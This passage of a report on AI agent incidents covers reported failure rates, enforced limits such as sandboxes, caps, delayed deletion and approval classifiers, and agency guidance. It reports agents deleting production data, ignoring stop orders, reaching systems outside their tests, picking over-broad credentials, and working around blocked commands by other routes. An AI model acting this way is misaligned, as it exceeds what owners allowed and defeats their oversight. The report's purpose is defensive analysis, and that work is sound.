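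ROGUE-AI's ten settings don't include marketing. Marketing agents are less common than coding agents, but the AI Village experiment produced dozens of false emails in two weeks without anyone trying to make it fail. It would be surprising if marketing agents never failed in live use, so under-reporting is the better explanation for the lack of reported cases.

### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

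Wang and colleagues' ROGUE-AI catalogue lists 13 unprovoked incidents for 2025 and 77 for January to October 2026. Incidents involving an attacker rose from 50 to 59 between the same periods. Per month, unprovoked incidents increased about sevenfold and those involving an attacker by about 40%.

This doesn't mean that each agent became seven times as likely to fail. The number of reported incidents is

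runs × harmful failures per run × share of failures that people report.

Any of the three can push the total up. Suppose that reported incidents grow sixfold while runs grow tenfold:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 1 million | 10 million |
| Reported incidents | 10 | 60 |
| Reported incidents per million runs | 10 | 6 |
| Actual failures per million runs, if people report 1% in both years | 1,000 | 600 |
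| The same, if the reported share doubles to 2% | 1,000 | 300 |
| The same, if the reported share halves to 0.5% | 1,000 | 1,200 |

Suppose agents complete ten times as many runs and the news reports six times as many incidents. The reported rate per run falls by 40%. But the actual rate also depends on the share of incidents that people report. If they become used to agents' mistakes and that share halves, the actual rate rises by 20%.

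Agent use has grown. Anthropic reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and judging by GitHub's figures, agent-drafted pull requests rose at least sixfold from March to September. This growth could account for most or all of the increase in unprovoked coding incidents. Reporting has probably changed too. About 27 of ROGUE-AI's 90 unprovoked incidents appear, from its totals, to have come from developers' own evaluations, so some of the rise may reflect developers testing more or publishing more of their findings.

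Data on self-driving cars show that public reports of incidents can differ greatly from official records. California requires companies testing these cars to report every collision and the miles they drive. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared those figures with the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports. The two monthly series were only weakly correlated (0.123, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The database had at most 4 incidents in any month, while the state register had up to 22.

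The number of incidents in the database stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024 while the cars drove more, so incidents per million miles appeared to fall, but the decline could be due to chance (p = 0.274). The mismatch is partly because the database also covers crashes outside California and overrepresents dramatic ones. Agents have no equivalent of the state register, so nobody can make this comparison for them.

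### Rates from real sessions

The best available denominator comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They collected 20,574 coding sessions that developers had made public, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. GPT-5.4 then searched the logs for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. It found 16,118 such episodes:

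- About 90% cost the developer only effort or trust.
- 1,361 caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build.
- 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse. Examples include deleting work that the developer hadn't saved to the project's history and publishing a release without permission.

Eleven in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,870. With so few cases, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from roughly one in 1,000 to one in 3,700. The severity labels are a bigger problem, because GPT-5.4 agreed with the human experts only 64% of the time. In about 150 more episodes, it was unclear from the log whether there was any damage. Tang and colleagues also counted only failures that a developer mentioned in the conversation, so they missed damage that nobody noticed. Developers who make their sessions public may not be typical either.

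Even so, the estimate suggests that little of the damage reaches the collections. Agents drafted over 44 million pull requests in September 2026. If each took one session, a rate of one in 1,870 would mean about 24,000 cases of hard-to-reverse damage that month. ROGUE-AI has 67 coding incidents from 22 months, many of them demonstrations. Even if the rate for today's agents were a hundredth of that estimate, September would still have produced about 240 cases. Most cases would be losses too small for journalists to cover, so the gap doesn't mean that thousands of disasters like the PocketOS deletion are going unreported.

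Objections per user message fell significantly between February 2025 and April 2026. Better models may explain part of the drop, but so may the growing use of command-line agents, which take on larger jobs with less supervision and draw fewer objections per message. When command-line agents cause damage, it reaches systems outside the project in 7.8% of cases, compared with 1.6% for agents inside a code editor. In over 90% of the episodes with a visible fix, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. An agent working unattended overnight has nobody to object, so its rate of lasting damage could be much higher.

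Wang and colleagues measured a different rate, how often agents cause harm once they meet a known hazard. They rebuilt 96 of their incidents offline in 108 versions, nearly all paired with a control that was identical except that it lacked the hazard blamed in the original report. In the rebuilt Replit case, the project's tests used the live database, while in the control they used a temporary one. Five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it.

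Differences between the rebuilt situations explained 75% of the variation in harm, while the choice of model explained only 2%. None of the five models repeated Lobstar Wilde's transfer of its tokens, although an older, much smaller model did. Codex and Claude Code, running unattended, asked for permission in the Replit scenario instead of wiping the data. But each product ran the scenario only three times, and an agent that fails half the time would still pass all three runs about one time in eight.

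Every session was built around a hazard, so these percentages can't serve as failure rates for ordinary work. A model that fails in 25% of such situations would cause harm once in 4,000 runs if it encountered one in every 1,000 runs, and once in 400,000 if it encountered one in every 100,000. Nobody has measured how often agents encounter these hazards in live use.

Anthropic's data come closest to showing how often these failures occur. Of the tool calls it classified, 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. Most of the irreversible actions were presumably what the owner wanted, so the 0.8% figure measures opportunities for lasting harm rather than failures. The classification also treats each call separately, so it can't detect a harmful chain whose individual steps all look harmless.

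## Limits on what a chain of actions can do

An owner who wants to cap an agent's spending at $500 can write the limit in the task, or can have the host block any purchase that would take the total past it. The model may not follow the written instruction, but the block works whatever the model outputs.

In ordinary use, agents don't always follow instructions. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 56 involved instructions that the agent didn't follow. In 38 of these the agent ignored an instruction, and in 28 the host had dropped the instruction while shortening a long conversation (some reports involved both). A better model might obey more of the instructions it receives, but it can't obey one that is no longer in its context. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent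 to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

Enforcement also does better under attack, as Kodathala's test of an outside gateway showed.

Instructions are still useful for things that software can't easily measure, such as whether an email will annoy a customer. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, recommends using access controls to stop an agent from calling a forbidden tool, rather than a prompt telling it not to. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA advises adding monitoring or human review.

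### What enforced limits cost

Enforced limits block legitimate work. In 41 of Zhong's reports, a sandbox didn't suit the job, and some sandboxes stopped agents from running tests or building the program. Hosts often offer to rerun the blocked command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, users turn the sandbox off. One Cursor user disabled its delete protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

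Limits also need upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

A limit in the wrong place may have no effect. In 77 reports, the host restricted its own file tools, but the agent could do the same thing through the shell. If the host also blocks the usual delete command in the shell, the agent can delete the file with a line of Python. Jarmak similarly distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible, from an effective gate, which connects the decision to the software that carries out the action. The simplest way for a company to find out which it has is to attempt a forbidden action before deployment, as IMDA recommends.

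### Which limit addresses which failure

| Limit | Failure it mainly addresses | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard cap on spending or turns | Excessive compute use, infinite loops | A single cheap but harmful call, and charges on another account |
| Narrow, short-lived credential | Unauthorised data access | Misuse of whatever the key permits |
| Separate test and production systems | Unvalidated code | Mistakes that reach production in a release |
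| Sandbox | Unvalidated code, unauthorised data access | Files inside it and any outside connection |
| Trial run on a copy | Unvalidated code | Effects outside the copy, such as sent emails |
| Delayed deletion and separate backups | Unvalidated code | Leaked data, and damage nobody notices in time |
| Automatic cut-off after repeated errors | Infinite loops | Harmful calls that succeed |
| Human approval | All four, if the person notices the problem | Requests that people accept without reading |

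In tests by Zhang, Xia and colleagues, hard caps held spending very close to the limit. Turn limits in the popular frameworks are just as strict if they cover the whole loop.

A credential can have a short lifetime as well as a narrow scope. If the key in the PocketOS case had expired an hour after Crane created it, it would probably have been useless by the time the agent found it. But one incident can't show how much harm short lifetimes would prevent overall. IMDA recommends that an agent's authority last only for a set time or session, and that it never exceed the authority of the person it acts for. This is difficult with existing systems, which mostly fix permissions in advance and are designed for one individual per identity. They work poorly when an agent serves several people or starts sub-agents.

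Agents can also create overly broad credentials themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude chose a role with full administrative control, but an automatic check blocked it.

The rebuilt incidents in the ROGUE-AI study, such as the Replit one, provide some evidence for separating test and production systems, since current models rarely caused harm once the hazard was gone. But the study combines many kinds of hazard, so it doesn't isolate the effect of separation. Test and production systems also need different credentials. PocketOS had a separate staging system, but its agent still found a key that worked on production.

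### Sandboxes and trial runs

A sandbox that contains only the project's files can prevent damage elsewhere on the computer. Of Zhong's reports of actual or demonstrated harm, 42% involved files or secrets outside the project. Even a perfect sandbox would therefore not have prevented the other 58%, in which the agent damaged the project itself.

Sandboxes can also have unintended openings. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes incidents, made public in July and August, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI reached systems outside their tests. Several did so through a configuration error or an internet connection left open by mistake.

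A trial run lets an agent act on a copy so that someone can inspect the result before it becomes real. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that does this for every command:

1. The agent appears to be changing the real files, but YoloFS stores the changes separately.
2. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed.
3. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot.
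4. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent reads a protected file.

The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the damage occurred in ten tasks, and in the other the agent asked the user first. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it accepted the changes as normal, but the user could still discard them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS also cut interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, with about the same success rate.

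These results are encouraging, but the tests were small. Zhong and colleagues designed both the tool and the tasks, and the 11 projects had at most 41 lines of code each. In a project with thousands of changed files, the agent and the user could both miss a deletion. YoloFS also can't recall an email or reverse a trade.

### Delayed deletion and separate backups

With delayed deletion, the provider hides the data immediately but keeps it for a set period so the owner can restore it. Railway's 48-hour window would have saved the PocketOS database. The right length depends on how long a mistake could go unnoticed. If an agent deletes a disk at 6 p.m. on Friday, the 48 hours end at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before the staff return on Monday. A week would be much safer and would usually cost only a few more days of storage.

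The delay doesn't help if the agent overwrites the data, which was slightly more common than deletion in Zhong's reports. To recover from that, the owner needs older copies stored under a credential the agent can't reach. Git doesn't normally provide this, because it keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, which an agent can delete along with everything else. It also skips any files the programmer has told it to ignore, which often include large files and those that hold secrets.

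### Automatic cut-offs

An automatic cut-off blocks a tool that keeps failing. AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* suggests blocking a tool when half of its calls in a 60-second period fail, or after five timeouts in a row. After 30 seconds, the software tests whether the tool works again. AWS offers these numbers as examples and gives no test results for them.

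In the $50,000 loop that Mandiant reported, the agent made more than four calls a second. A cut-off after 60 seconds would have stopped it at around 250 calls, or about $830, if the cut-off applied to the paid calls. The tool that formatted the record failed, and the agent may have kept trying paid corrections with other tools that worked. Blocking only the broken tool might not have ended the loop, so the host also needs to count failures across the whole run.

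A chain with a cut-off still needs a cap, because testing a tool every 30 seconds means 2,880 calls a day if the tool never recovers. The threshold also has to suit the action, and for orders the host should stop after one timeout. In the earlier example of lost trade confirmations, a cut-off after five timeouts would have allowed five $2,000 orders, leaving 10% of the portfolio in one company instead of 2%.

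Claude Code also counts refusals. In its auto mode, a second model, called a *classifier*, judges each requested action and can block it. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the host goes back to asking the user, or ends the run if no user is available. This limits how many times an agent can respond to a refusal by trying another route. Neither of Anthropic's posts explains how the company chose these numbers.

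### Do people read what they approve?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. That could be reasonable, since most requests are harmless. Anthropic tested whether people notice the dangerous ones by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of those testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

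The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked 89.6%. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than real owners. Anthropic makes the classifier, so it has an interest in the result.

A classifier is less dependable than a fixed limit because a model still makes the decision. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. It also blocked 0.4% of harmless calls. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

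Defenders of human approval argue that people would make better decisions if they received fewer and better-chosen approval requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people pay more attention to plans, but many may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better information helps. In one of their scenarios, the user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless unless the person knows what the agent put in the file. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

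| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

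Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best design, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with a short description. At 100 requests a day, reviewing them would take 55 minutes instead of 27, so better requests are practical only if there are fewer of them.

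Showing people fewer approval requests doesn't by itself improve their oversight. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who judged every action blocked about 60% of the seven. Others set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw 10.9 requests on average but blocked only about 40% of the seven. Most had chosen "ask" as their rule, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests they saw. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, Yan counted an unrequested call to confirm a flight as overreach, and nearly everyone allowed it.

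Products can make the problem worse by treating a tired user's approvals as lasting preferences. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn against this in *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. They also recommend letting users reject a whole approach, so that an agent can't respond to a refused deletion by deleting the same files another way. Commercial agents currently offer limited choices. According to the review *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the usual alternative to frequent approval is a model that reviews the agent's actions, and users may have little control over that model.

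A company can instead decide which requests need human review by how much harm the action could do. IMDA describes how the software company Dayos divides its internal IT requests. Its agent handles 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer has to approve. It doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include production deployments. Someone also audits a sample of the automatic actions every two weeks. The example doesn't include error rates, but dividing requests this way lets engineers concentrate on far fewer decisions.

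### A worked example

Suppose a small company's agent manages a $100,000 portfolio and maintains the company's website and customer database. Software outside the model enforces three limits:

- The agent can spend at most $200 a day on computing and services.
- No single order can exceed 2% of the portfolio, or $2,000.
- The provider waits 48 hours before deleting anything.

The agent buys shares only with cash, so even if the shares become worthless, it can't lose more than it invested.

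| Situation | Spending | Trading | Deleted data | Worst direct loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One day, one order | $200 | $2,000 | Recoverable | $2,200 |
| One day, 50 orders | $200 | $100,000 | Recoverable | $100,200 |
| 6 p.m. Friday to 9 a.m. Monday, market closed | $800 | $0 | Lost | $800 and the database |

The 2% limit applies to each order but doesn't restrict the number of orders, so the worst loss could exceed $2,200 a day. An agent stuck in a loop could invest the whole portfolio in one company, $2,000 at a time. The broker's checks under the market access rule might not stop it, because the customer has the money to cover the orders. If the owner applies the 2% limit to each day's orders combined, the worst loss is $2,200 a day. A 10% fall in the shares, which is much more likely than a total loss, would then cost $200.

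The weekend row includes four daily allowances because the agent can spend $200 on Friday evening, $200 on each day of the weekend and $200 early on Monday. The deletion window also closes before anyone returns to work.

None of the three limits would stop the agent from emailing the customer database to a stranger, which costs almost nothing and deletes no data. They also wouldn't stop it from publishing a false claim, breaking the website or overwriting every customer's address. The cost of legal action and lost customers could far exceed $2,200.

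A cap can cause harm if it takes effect at a bad moment. If the $200 runs out halfway through a deployment, the website may stay broken until the next day. The host should therefore keep a small reserve that the agent can use only to finish or reverse the current step.

### What the guidance asks for

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, has published a similar list for agents and linked its entries to known cases, including EchoLeak (OWASP, 2025). Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, names all ten categories. Several match failures described here, including tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, unexpected code execution and cascading failures. No category is named for overspending or endless loops, although tool misuse or cascading failures could include them. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that the main principle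 is "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as it needs for safe, bounded tasks. OWASP also asks for narrow permissions, strict input checks and human oversight.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by the US standards agency NIST with two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for when an agent gets out of control. They include stopping the unwanted activity, strengthening containment before restarting the agent, and notifying the government and anyone affected. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that use them. NIST is also working on permissions. ExecutiveGov reports that it plans to adapt its existing security controls to systems with one or several agents, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*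 (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and obtain authorisation.

Singapore's framework is for companies that deploy agents, and it covers ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. IMDA asks these companies to assess whether each action is reversible, restrict the agent's tools and data, and require approval for high-stakes or irreversible steps, such as payments above a set amount. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously watch every agent, so it also recommends checking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves everything within two seconds probably provides little protection.

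The American guidance also defines an incident more narrowly than OWASP's list suggests. NIST, NSA and CISA count an action as a "control incident" only if neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. This definition would cover the Medicare breach but not a theft through prompt injection, even though hijacking an agent's goal is the first item on OWASP's list. A company that based its emergency plan on the NIST definition alone could therefore be unprepared for such a theft.
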